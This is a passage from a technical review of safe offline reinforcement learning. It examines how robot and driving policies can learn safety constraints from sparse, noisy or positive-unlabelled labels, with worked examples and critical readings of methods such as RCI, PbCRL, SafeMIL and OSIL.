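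Stopping a run early doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the supervisor considers everything before an emergency stop safe. This fits the paper's setting, in which people correct the robot before it leaves the safe region. In a log of crashes, the same rule would label the coasting before each crash as safe.

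### Redistribution-based Cost Inference

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, try to recover the missing step labels from stop times. Their method, RCI, gives a run a total cost of 1 if it contains an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and discards everything after the first unsafe step. A neural network then learns to predict the total from the opening steps of a run. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction:

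$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1}$$

Here $\hat C_t$ is the total the network predicts from the run up to and including step *t*, and it is zero before the first step. At the end of the run, RCI adds whatever is needed to make the costs sum to the labelled total.

For the coasting driver, the prediction might be 0.05 at 14 m, 0.10 at 12 m, 0.70 just after the 10 m point and 0.95 at 8 m. The costs are then 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.25, with a final correction of 0.05. Most of the cost now falls where the driver should have braked. If another driver brakes in time, the prediction rises to 0.10 and then falls back to zero, so braking receives a negative cost that cancels the earlier costs.

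Gelo and colleagues prove that this redistribution leaves the original problem unchanged. Every run keeps the same total, so every policy has the same expected total and the same policies meet the budget. The proof holds however badly the network predicts, so it does not guarantee that the redistribution is useful. For example, a network that always predicts zero would leave the whole charge on the last step, where it started. The proof also applies only to undiscounted totals. Many learners, including the one used in these experiments, discount later costs, so a charge counts for more when it moves earlier.

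The prediction can rise for reasons unrelated to the driver's choices. If most recorded crashes happen in the rain, switching on the wipers could raise the predicted cost and be assigned part of the blame. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the charges reflect statistical associations and may identify risky situations instead of the actions that caused them.

RCI was tested on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. Each environment had 5,000 recorded episodes. The policies that produced them had learned to maximise task reward without regard to safety, so violations were common. An automated evaluator found the first unsafe step in each episode. On the highway, a step was unsafe if the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle.

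Gelo and colleagues report that RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold in both environments, but they do not name the baseline and publish the violation rates only as bar charts, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. They found no statistically significant loss of reward on the highway (*p* = 0.35), but with so few training runs the test could have missed a moderate one.

Maps of the learned costs show more directly that RCI also assigned cost to positions before the end of a run. A policy trained on the raw stop labels assigned almost no cost to positions dangerously close to other vehicles, except where the run ended. With RCI, the cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

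For each method, Gelo and colleagues trained policies with several cost budgets and evaluated the one with the fewest violations. They probably picked it by test driving, which a designer with only a log could not do. All the methods had this advantage, so it affects the absolute violation rates more than the comparison between methods.

TraCeS assigns blame to individual steps by estimating the probability that a run is still free of violations after each one. Each step multiplies this probability by a factor of at most 1, and the step's cost is the negative logarithm of that factor. A step that halves the probability therefore has a cost of $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, and no step has a negative cost. TraCeS isn't an offline method, however, because the policy trains in a simulator and the labeller keeps labelling new runs.

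### Wrong stop times and wrong verdicts

Gelo and colleagues corrupted the highway labels in two tests. In the first, they moved each stop time up to 15 steps earlier or later. In the second, they flipped the safe/unsafe labels of a random 20% of runs and gave each safe run relabeled as unsafe a random stop time. Both kinds of error increased violations less for RCI than for the two other methods that used the stop labels.

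The shifted stops are the easier test for RCI. A run that ended in a violation still has a total of 1 wherever the stop falls, so the network's target doesn't change. A reversed verdict does change the target, but random reversals mostly weaken the signal without moving it. If a situation leads to a violation with probability *p*, then after 20% of the verdicts are reversed, the share of "unsafe" verdicts is

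$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

Suppose the true risk jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 when the car passes the 10 m point. The prediction now rises from 0.26 to 0.62, so the charge shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36 but still falls on the right step. The final correction puts the remaining error back into the data. A clean run with a reversed verdict receives a charge of about 0.8 at its random stop time. Across many runs, these false charges should scatter over harmless situations.

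Real supervisors make more consistent errors than those in the test, where the shifts were as often early as late. Someone who needs 0.7 seconds to react will stop nearly every run about seven steps late. RCI should tolerate a constant delay fairly well because the total stays the same. A nervous supervisor who stops every fast approach at 15 m causes a worse problem, because the verdict itself is wrong in the same way each time and the network will learn that 15 m is too close.

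### When most alarms are false

Violations are rare in careful driving, so even an accurate labeller can produce mostly false alarms. If 1% of 100,000 recorded steps are unsafe, a labeller that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones will flag 950 unsafe steps and 1,980 safe ones.

| | Unsafe steps | Safe steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 1,980 | 2,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,020 | 97,070 |
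| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 2,930 flags, or 32%, are right. The labeller is correct on 98% of all steps, but a labeller that never flagged anything would be correct on 99%. If 30% of the steps were unsafe, as they might be in recordings of a robot in training, 95% of the same labeller's flags would be right.

The effect of the false alarms depends on how the learner uses them. Behaviour cloning on the unflagged steps would lose 2% of the safe data, which is usually harmless. A method like SAFER lowers the likelihood of flagged actions, and two thirds of those would actually be safe. Methods with a cost budget are also sensitive to false alarms. A policy that never breaks the rule would appear to commit 20 violations in every 1,000 steps, so no policy could meet a budget of zero, or even ten.

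Misses have the opposite effect. The 50 missed violations make up only 0.05% of the unflagged steps, but a cloned policy will copy them as examples of good behaviour. They are also much harder to find than false alarms. Someone who rechecks 100 flags will find about 68 false alarms, but would have to recheck about 1,900 unflagged steps on average to find one miss.

A second labeller can remove most of the false alarms with little extra work. If that person has the same error rates as the first, makes errors independently and checks only the 2,930 flags, about 942 flags will remain and 96% of them will be right. However, the second check will miss another 48 violations.

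Rechecking relies on the two labellers making independent mistakes. If both find hard braking near a wall alarming and flag it every time, rechecking changes nothing, and filtering out the flagged steps removes the recordings that show how to stop in time. Systematic misses are just as easy to overlook. If skids make up 2% of violations, a labeller who never recognises a skid can still catch 95% of violations, but every skid will be labelled as safe driving.

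Random errors can be corrected on average. With the error rates above, the flagged share of a policy's steps is $0.02 + 0.93p$, where *p* is its true violation rate. A designer who knows both error rates can solve for *p*. For example, if 2.93% of steps are flagged, the true rate is 1%. Systematic errors occur at different rates in different situations, so a single correction would be too large in some and too small in others.

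### What 10% noise means

Gong and colleagues tested their offline method, PreSa, on safety labels derived from DSRL's true costs, with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random. In BallRun, where a simulated ball has to move fast between two boundaries, the policy's average cost rose from 0.09 times the budget with correct labels to 0.37, 0.92 and 1.49 times with 10%, 20% and 30% reversed. Its reward also rose, from 0.19 to 0.29, so judged by reward alone, the policy seemed to improve. A simulated drone on a similar course had about the same cost at every noise level.

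Reversing 30% of the task performance comparisons instead cut the reward on DroneCircle from 0.54 to 0.18, while the cost fell from 0.72 to 0.40. Collecting the two judgements separately therefore limited how much errors in one could damage the other.

Reversing the same percentage of labels can do very different damage in different datasets. At the strictest of Gong and colleagues' three budgets, 15,955 of BallRun's 20,000 segments were unsafe. Reversing 10% of the labels would leave 97% of the "unsafe" labels correct, but 30% of the segments labelled "safe" would actually be unsafe. This may explain why the cost of a policy that cloned only "safe" segments rose from 1.13 to 3.98 times the budget. In the log with 1% unsafe steps, randomly reversing 10% of the labels would leave nearly all the "safe" labels correct, but only 8% of the "unsafe" ones.

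PreSa also needed enough labels to keep its cost within budget. Across eight tasks, its average cost was about twice the budget with 100 labelled pairs of clips, slightly over budget with 500 and within budget with 2,000. The average reward hardly changed.

Low and colleagues reversed up to 20% of TraCeS's labels and found that the errors affected robots differently. With a cost limit of 25, a hopping robot's average cost rose from 18 to 49. On AntRun, the cost rose only from 23 to 26, but the reward fell by more than a third because the robot became too cautious.

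### Correct comparisons and underestimated costs

A learner can make systematic errors even when every label is right. Li and colleagues found this in the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to learn from comparisons. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the estimated cost of run $\tau$, the model's probability that people will judge $\tau_1$ safer than $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat C(\tau_1) - \hat C(\tau_2)}}$$

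Comparing two runs depends only on the difference between their costs, so adding the same amount to every run's cost changes nothing. Comparisons alone therefore can't show where "unsafe" begins. Li and colleagues also collect a safe-or-unsafe label for each run, which sets the limit.

Even a model that ranks runs correctly and puts each on the correct side of the budget can get the average cost wrong. Suppose three runs have true costs of 0, 5 and 100, and the budget is 20. The average is 35, so the policy is over budget. If the model estimates 0, 5 and 25, its average is 10, and the policy would appear to be within budget. Safety costs often have such extreme values, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another soon afterwards.

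Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs further above the limit, by a margin they call a dead zone. On a navigation task called Button, with a limit of 40, the standard model classified 82% of runs correctly and PbCRL classified 80%. But the policy trained with the standard model had a true cost of 51, against 38 with PbCRL, so choosing the model with the higher label accuracy would have meant choosing the unsafe policy.

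Li and colleagues then added wrong preference labels and measured the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions. This distance grows with how far the learned costs would have to move to match the true costs. Goal is another navigation task, and Block is a driving task on a partly blocked road. The baseline is the standard model.

| Wrong labels | Goal, PbCRL | Goal, baseline | Block, PbCRL | Block, baseline |
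|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL with 10% wrong labels still had a lower error than the baseline with none. But its error had more than doubled, and at 30% its advantage was gone. On Block, the two methods were nearly equal at every level of wrong labels except the highest. Li and colleagues attribute the slower deterioration on Block to the clear structure of a road, with its lane lines and minimum distances between vehicles.

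These figures describe the learned costs, and the noise test gives no violation rates for the resulting policies. It is unclear whether only the comparisons contained errors or the safe-or-unsafe bits did too. PbCRL is only partly offline, since 2,000 of its 20,000 label queries came during live practice.

### Studies with human labellers

All of these noise results come from simulated labels, which a program computed from the true costs and then corrupted at random. A few studies used labels from people, on a much smaller scale.

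Gong and colleagues collected human labels for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People gave binary safety labels and compared task performance in separate sessions, so that one answer would be less likely to influence the other. They later judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each run, and rated 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 63% for a method that first learned separate models of reward and cost.

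A third policy learned from a single overall preference that combined performance and safety, and people rated 77% of its runs safe. This is weak evidence for asking about safety separately. Judging from the percentages, each method had about 60 runs, so the gap between PreSa's 85% and this policy's 77% is about five runs and could be chance. Even PreSa's policy drove unsafely in about one run in seven.

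Low and colleagues had a person label whether a simulated two-legged "cheetah" fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes per training run, TraCeS produced a policy that stayed upright in 20 of 30 tests, compared with 15 for RLSF and 10 for a simpler baseline. A fall is easy to see, so this task probably produced fewer labelling errors than judging whether a car passed too close.

Xie and colleagues had people correct a robot in two simulation games and on a real arm that poured water. People nudged the robot while it moved instead of grading recordings, and the method used only the direction of each nudge. The robot learned live, updating its constraint after each correction. A few tens of corrections were enough to learn the constraint, partly because a designer had chosen in advance which features it could depend on. Such a correction also avoids much of the attribution problem,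 because it comes before the violation and shows what the robot should do instead. Logs of safety drivers taking the wheel may contain similar information if they include the steering and braking that followed.

People's errors are likely to be less random than the simulated ones, because people get tired, react late and misjudge distances from a camera image, and they tend to do so in the same situations each time. Gong and colleagues had no true costs for their driving tasks, so they could not measure how often their labellers were wrong. Without such measurements, a designer can't tell whether 5% or 30% noise is more realistic, or whether random reversals resemble human mistakes.

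## Learning from a few bad examples and a large unlabelled pool

A company that operates delivery robots may have incident reports for a few unsafe runs and a large archive of runs that nobody has reviewed. The archive is an unlabelled pool, in which most runs are probably safe but some contain unreported violations. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from this kind of data. "Positive" means the labelled class, which here is the unsafe runs.

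### Correcting the loss for hidden unsafe clips

The simplest approach is to treat the whole pool as safe and train an ordinary classifier. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that this can badly bias the estimated probabilities, especially if the pool contains many positives (here, unsafe examples).

Suppose the pool has 10,000 short driving clips, 500 of them unsafe, and the designer also has 50 clips labelled unsafe. One classifier flags 80% of unsafe clips and 2% of safe ones, so it flags 400 unsafe clips and 190 safe ones in the pool. Another classifier never flags anything.

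| | Useful classifier | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe clips missed | 10 | 50 |
| Pool clips flagged | 590 | 0 |
| Apparent mistakes if the whole pool counts as safe | 600 | 50 |
| Real mistakes in the pool | 290 | 500 |

If training counted every clip in the pool as safe, it would favour the classifier that flags nothing over the useful one. It would count 600 mistakes by the useful classifier, but 400 of those are unsafe clips that it correctly flagged.

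The remedy is to subtract these from the loss. Let $u$ be the share of the pool that is unsafe. With full labels, the average loss would be

$$R = u\,L_P(1) + (1-u)\,L_S(0)$$

Here $L_P(1)$ is the average loss on unsafe clips when the right answer is "unsafe", and $L_S(0)$ is the average loss on safe clips when the right answer is "safe". Nobody has labelled any safe clips, so the designer can't compute $L_S(0)$ directly. But the pool is a mixture, so its loss when every clip counts as safe is $L_U(0) = u\,L_P(0) + (1-u)\,L_S(0)$. Rearranging this and substituting it gives

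$$R = u\,L_P(1) + L_U(0) - u\,L_P(0)$$

The designer can estimate every loss in this formula from the labelled clips and the pool. If each wrong answer adds a loss of 1, the useful classifier's average loss is $0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.059 - 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.029$. The average loss for flagging nothing is 0.05. These losses match the 290 and 500 real mistakes in 10,000 clips.

A large neural network can memorise the few labelled clips and make $L_P(0)$ so large that subtracting $u\,L_P(0)$ pushes the estimated loss on safe clips below zero, which is impossible for a real loss. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the last two terms with $\max\{0,\; L_U(0) - u\,L_P(0)\}$. This fixed the overfitting in tests on image, text and numerical data, with 1,000 labelled positives each.

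The correction doesn't help every model equally. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, compared methods on 14 datasets, none involving robots, in which 1% to 14% of the cases were positive. Scores measured how well each method ranked positives above negatives, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When a quarter of the positives had labels, a classifier based on decision trees scored 0.59 if it treated the pool as negative and 0.81 with Kiryo and colleagues' corrected loss, compared with 0.90 when it had full labels. A neural network with the same corrected loss scored only 0.54. The datasets had at most 5,000 cases, which may be too few for that network, but the corrected loss alone doesn't guarantee that a network will work well.

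A larger unlabelled pool cannot make up for too few bad examples. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently complex classes of rules, the learner needs a minimum number of bad examples and a minimum number of unlabelled ones, however many it has of the other kind. Halving the permitted error quadruples both minimums.

### What a wrong share does

The formula needs $u$, and the data alone don't determine it. As *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, a small number of labels could mean that positives are rare or that people seldom label them. Fifty incident reports could come from a company with few incidents or from one with many incidents that staff seldom report.

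*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) suggests using domain knowledge or labelling a small random sample. If 5% of the pool is unsafe, 200 random clips will contain ten unsafe ones on average. If a sample contains exactly ten, the unsafe share of the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 9%.

With an estimate of 2%, the useful classifier has a loss of 0.047 and flagging nothing has a loss of 0.02, so training again favours flagging nothing. This happens for any estimate below about 3.7%. An estimate of 8% favours flagging too much, because it subtracts more flags than the classifier got right, and the loss then understates false alarms.

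*Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) gives the exact error in the estimated false-alarm rate $F$, where $T$ is the share of unsafe clips that the classifier catches and $\hat u$ is the estimate of $u$:

$$\hat F - F = \frac{u - \hat u}{1 - \hat u}\,(T - F)$$

With $\hat u = 0.02$, the useful classifier's false-alarm rate appears to be 4.4% instead of 2%. The error grows with $T - F$, so a wrong share distorts the scores of good classifiers most. For a related multi-class method, *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) proves that the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the error in the shares.

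Kiryo and colleagues tested what happens when the share of positive cases is estimated up to 20% too low or too high. On handwritten digits, underestimates did more harm than overestimates, and on small photographs the estimate that was 20% too high worked best. They suggest that a higher estimate counteracts overfitting. But 40% to 50% of the cases in their datasets were positive. If only a few per cent of a pool is unsafe, an estimate could easily be wrong by half, far more than they tested.

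### Safe Skill Planning

In Safe Skill Planning, Zhang and Guo apply Kiryo and colleagues' loss to skills. They first train SPiRL's skill model on demonstrations, then train a risk predictor on state-skill pairs. A pair counts as unsafe if the recorded trajectory reaches a violation within the next *H* steps, the length of one skill. All other pairs go into the unlabelled pool, because a decision that led to no violation may still have come close to one.

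The driver who coasts past the 10 m point hits the wall 1.3 seconds later. If a skill lasts ten steps, or one second, only the last second before the crash counts as unsafe, so the moment at the 10 m point goes into the unlabelled pool. An ordinary classifier would treat that moment as safe, but the corrected loss at least lets the predictor rate it as dangerous if it resembles the labelled unsafe examples.

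The labels can also be attached to the wrong skill. Near the end of a trajectory, too few actions remain to encode a full skill, so Zhang and Guo pair each recorded state with a skill drawn from the skill prior instead of the one the demonstrator used. If a driver coasted into the wall but the prior supplies a braking skill, braking will be labelled unsafe. The predictor may therefore learn which states are dangerous better than it learns which skills are. Live practice later adds some pairs that contain the skill the robot actually used.

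To act, the robot uses the predictor to search for a safer skill:

1. It samples a set of candidate skills from the current policy and fits a bell curve to them.
2. It samples new candidates from the curve, ranks them by predicted risk and refits the curve to those with the lowest risk.
3. It repeats this several times, then draws a skill from the final curve and carries it out.

Ranking skills by predicted risk makes the method less sensitive to errors in $\hat u$, the estimated share of unsafe pairs in the pool. With unlimited data, the predictor that minimises the corrected loss gives a pair *x* the risk $\hat u\, f_P(x)/f_U(x)$, where $f_P$ and $f_U$ are how often *x* occurs among the labelled unsafe pairs and in the pool. An error in $\hat u$ multiplies all the predictions by the same factor, so the order stays the same unless some predictions reach 1. However, some skill always ranks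 as least risky, even in a safe-but-infeasible state, where every skill leads to a violation. The search may also pick skills whose risk the network underestimates. Zhang and Guo show that predicted risk falls over six rounds of the search, but they measure it with the same predictor that guides the search.

They tested the method on four simulated robots. An episode ended in a violation if the robot fell over or its head hit the ground. They trained each method live for a million steps, and the risk predictor kept learning from new violations. The score below is the reward per step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over five runs. Recovery RL learns a fallback policy from the demonstrations, and SMBPO is the method of Thomas and colleagues.

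| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Skill Planning | 23.5 | 173.7 | 8.9 | 0.72 |
| Recovery RL | 13.1 | 146.3 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| SMBPO | 28.7 | 147.0 | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| CPQ | 11.8 | 92.3 | 6.2 | 0.38 |

Safe Skill Planning had the highest score on three robots, but its lead on Humanoid was negligible, and its leads on Cheetah and Hopper were smaller than one standard deviation of its own results. The score also doesn't measure the absolute level of safety, since a method that halves both its reward and its violations keeps the same score.

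Zhang and Guo's ablations support the risk predictor more directly. On Ant and Hopper, performance fell when they replaced the repeated search with a single round, and fell further when they removed the predictor.

They also reduced the amount of demonstration data:

| Share of the demonstrations | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.5 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Hopper | 8.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

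With a tenth of the data, the score fell by 57% on Ant and 44% on Hopper, below the scores of all three competing methods in the main comparison. The test reduced the data for both the skills and the risk predictor at once, so the decline could come from worse skills, too few violations or both.

### SafeMIL

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns entirely offline from a few "non-preferred" trajectories, which earn a high reward but break the safety constraint, and a larger unlabelled pool. It does this without estimating how much of the pool is unsafe. It uses multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of examples, called bags, instead of single examples.

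A bag in SafeMIL contains *K* trajectories or short trajectory segments. Each bag comes from either the known bad trajectories or the pool. Even if only 5% of the pool is safe, a pool bag of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one safe trajectory, and a bag of 128 has a 99.9% chance. If nearly all of the pool is safe, as in a typical fleet log, a bag of one is usually enough.

A network $\hat c$ predicts the cost of each step, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its contents:

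$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t, a_t)$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later steps. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model to give bags of bad trajectories higher scores than bags from the pool. The argument for this assumes that all bad trajectories have similar costs. Otherwise, a pool bag with one safe trajectory and several very bad ones could be worse than a labelled bag.

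Using segments of five or ten steps adds noise, because much of a bad trajectory may be harmless. If each bad trajectory had 1,000 steps and only one violated the constraint, a bag of 128 random five-step segments would have a 53% chance of containing no violation. The bad trajectories in SafeMIL's experiments had average costs of 88 to 325, so violations were much more common.

The policy then learns from the pool by behaviour cloning, which weights each trajectory by $e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta}$, where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the trajectory's predicted total cost. The experiments use $\beta = 0.5$, so a trajectory with a predicted cost of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a predicted cost of 3. The policy can only copy what is in the pool, so the pool must include safe trajectories that perform the task well.

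Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six DSRL tasks with 50 bad trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones. Both sets came from high-reward trajectories. They took the bad ones from the quarter with the highest costs and the safe ones from the quarter with the lowest, and left out everything in between. On the Ant task, the bad trajectories had an average cost of 221 and the safe ones 16. A real archive would contain many intermediate cases, which are harder to classify.

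The table shows each policy's cost minus that of a reference policy trained with the true reward and cost labels. A negative number means the policy had a lower cost than the reference.

| Task | Cloning the pool | Best other rival | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
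| Circle2, navigation | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Goal1, navigation | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Button1, navigation | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL did well on tasks with speed limits but unevenly on navigation tasks. On Circle2, its excess cost was eight times that of T-REX-WBC, a simpler method that learns to prefer pool trajectories to bad ones. On Button1, it had the highest average cost of all five methods, though only slightly higher than cloning. Neither result is visible from the published summary, which gives a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best rival. On Swimmer, the worst fifth of SafeMIL's runs had more than five times its average excess cost.

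Larger bags made the Swimmer policy safer up to a point, but on Goal1 bags of one and eight did slightly better than larger ones. Burnwal and colleagues did not vary the number of bad trajectories in these experiments.

### OSIL

A later method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), allows the pool to contain trajectories with any level of cost. Its cost model has an encoder that gives nearby steps of the same trajectory similar representations, followed by a simple layer that turns each representation into a cost between 0 and 1. The model is trained to assign a higher cost to bad trajectories than to those from the pool. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the pool also contains bad trajectories, but the method needs only the average difference to be right.

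OSIL uses the cost model to estimate the total future cost of each action, and adds this estimate as a penalty to behaviour cloning. The penalty gets a larger weight when the policy's actions have higher estimated costs than the recorded ones. This could help with the driver who coasts towards the wall, because the high costs close to the wall can raise the estimated cost of the earlier decision to coast. SafeMIL weights whole trajectories, so its weights don't distinguish a good decision from a bad one in the same run.

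On the same six tasks, OSIL's overall safety score was nearly 2.8 times better than that of the best competing method. SafeMIL wasn't included in the comparison, and the two methods used different pools, so their published results don't show which is safer. Burnwal and colleagues also ran OSIL with the true costs instead of the learned ones. This made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks but gave better results on Circle2. On Goal1 and Button1, the learned costs produced safe policies with lower rewards, so these policies may have been more cautious than necessary.

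The main test of dataset size used Circle2, where a simulated robot circles a central area and incurs costs for crossing boundaries. Burnwal and colleagues trained policies with 5, 10, 20 and 50 bad trajectories and an unlabelled pool of 673, then kept the 50 bad trajectories and cut the pool to 500, 200 and 100. Performance declined gradually in both cases, with no clear threshold below which the method stopped working. OSIL beat its rivals at every number of bad trajectories, but a policy trained on only five may still not have been safe enough to use.

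They also replaced 10%, 20% and 50% of the bad trajectories with random ones from the pool. Performance fell as the share of wrong labels rose, though OSIL still outperformed the other methods at 20%. The average costs help explain why the method tolerated these errors. The bad trajectories on Circle2 had an average cost of 248, compared with 130 in the pool. Replacing 20% of them would reduce this gap from 118 to about 94 on average, and replacing half would reduce it to 59. The labelled set would still be worse than the pool on average, so comparing the two would still give the right ordering.

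This test is milder than it sounds, because many of the replacements also broke the constraint. It also used only random errors and did not cover systematic ones, such as staff filing every hard stop as an incident.

### When the labelled examples are safe

Positive-unlabelled learning can also start from safe examples. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats every demonstrated state as a positive, safe example. The unlabelled examples come from a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator, within a margin of error. As in the inference from detours, the reward must be known, and a trajectory that earns more than the demonstrator's probably violates a constraint.

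Peng and Billard mark a policy's state as reliably unsafe if it is farther than a chosen distance from the nearest demonstrated states. They then train an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations and these unsafe states. They avoid the corrected loss because it would require the demonstrator and the policy to visit safe states in similar proportions, which they consider unrealistic.

The distance threshold replaces $u$ and is just as hard to choose. A threshold of zero forbids nearly every state that no demonstrator visited, while a large one forbids very little. For a simulated cheetah with an 18-dimensional state, Peng and Billard chose the threshold by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were unsafe.

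On a task where a simulated robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, a constraint learned from ten demonstrations covered 94% of the unsafe area, but only 48% of what it forbade was unsafe. The resulting policy violated the true constraint in 0.47% of steps but was much more cautious than necessary. In another test, the method learned a speed limit from 30 demonstrations, and the policy broke the limit in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for an earlier method.

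This approach needs no recorded failures, which is a major advantage over SafeMIL and OSIL. But it generates its unlabelled examples by repeatedly running new policies. This requires a simulator or a robot that can safely make mistakes, and the company with an archive and a file of incidents has neither.

### Failures missing from the bad examples

The corrected loss works if the labelled bad examples are a random sample of all the bad ones. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls this the "selected completely at random" assumption and notes that most positive-unlabelled methods rely on it. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) describes a common case where the assumption fails because the labelled and unlabelled positives contain the same subtypes in different proportions.

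Incident files are likely to have this problem, because people report collisions more reliably than skids without a collision. In the earlier example, suppose that 40 of the 50 labelled clips show a car driving into a wall and ten show a skid, but that the 500 hidden unsafe clips are half wall crashes and half skids. The classifier flags every wall crash and no skids. It catches 80% of the labelled clips, as before, but only 250 of the 500 hidden ones. If it still flags 590 clips in the pool, 340 of those are safe. With the 250 unsafe clips it misses, it makes 590 mistakes, more than the 500 it would make by flagging nothing, yet its loss under the formula is still 0.029.

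Zavitsanos and Paliouras derive the size of this error:

$$\text{bias} = u\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(w(x),\; \ell(x,1) - \ell(x,0)\big)$$

The covariance is taken over all unsafe clips. The weight $w(x)$ is the share of the clip's type in the labelled set divided by its share among all unsafe clips, which is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for wall crashes and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for skids. The difference $\ell(x,1) - \ell(x,0)$ is −1 for a clip the classifier flags and +1 for one it misses. The covariance is −0.6 and the bias is −0.03, which equals the estimated loss of 0.029 minus the true loss of 0.059.

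A designer who knows the true mix can correct the labelled set by giving each wall crash a weight of 0.625 and each skid a weight of 2.5. This works only if the labelled set contains some skids. If it has none, the formula subtracts nothing for the 250 skids in the pool, and training treats them all as safe driving.

Even a random set of bad examples can miss a type of failure. The table gives the chance of missing a given type for the set sizes in OSIL's test.

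| Bad examples | Type makes up 10% of failures | Type makes up 2% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |

OSIL's gradual decline on Circle2 doesn't test this, because the only way to incur a cost there is to cross a boundary. Five examples might show most of what there is to learn on such a task, but five examples from a delivery robot could miss most of the ways it can fail.

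Another OSIL experiment comes closer. Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward trajectories to the bad set on Circle2 and Goal1, so that fewer of its examples showed high-cost behaviour. None of the methods then learned a safe policy. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to high-cost behaviour being under-represented, and they warn that an agent may fail to avoid an important type of bad behaviour if the data doesn't include it. They also added low-reward trajectories to the pool, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bad set. A cleaner test would remove one type of failure from the bad examples, leave it in the pool, and count how often the learned policy fails in that way.

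A designer can check the incident file against a random sample of the archive, but this takes more labelling than estimating $u$. If 5% of clips are unsafe and a tenth of the unsafe clips are skids, the sample needs about 600 clips to have a 95% chance of including at least one skid. Estimating the proportion of skids well enough to reweight the examples would take several thousand.

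## Creating unsafe examples when none were recorded

A safe-only dataset contains no unsafe trajectories, and offline methods that expect recorded violations perform very badly on it. If the demonstrators' goal is known, their detours can reveal some unsafe routes. Otherwise the designer has to create unsafe examples, using a written rule, a simulator, a learned dynamics model or failures that people cause on purpose.

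### How offline methods fail on safe-only data

Xue and colleagues tested several methods on 17 simulated tasks with DSRL data, 12 about navigation and five with speed limits. They deleted every unsafe step from the training data but kept safe steps, including some from which a violation was already unavoidable. FISOR estimates which states are feasible and then maximises reward within them. LSPC trains a generative model to produce only safe actions, then searches its outputs for ones with high reward. CAPS trains a policy that proposes several actions, then picks one that satisfies the constraint and earns a high reward.

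| Method | Tasks within budget | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 of 17 | 0.36 | 4.44 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 0.38 | 4.96 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 0.38 | 6.99 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 0.50 | 10.70 |

A cost of 1 corresponds to ten violating steps per run, so FISOR averaged 107 violating steps. FISOR does well when its data includes violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports that FISOR, trained on the full datasets, averaged a reward of 0.33 and a cost of 0.39 on nine of these tasks. Without recorded violations, its reward on the same nine tasks was 0.53 and its cost was 12.5. The two papers used somewhat different training settings, but those are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference in cost.

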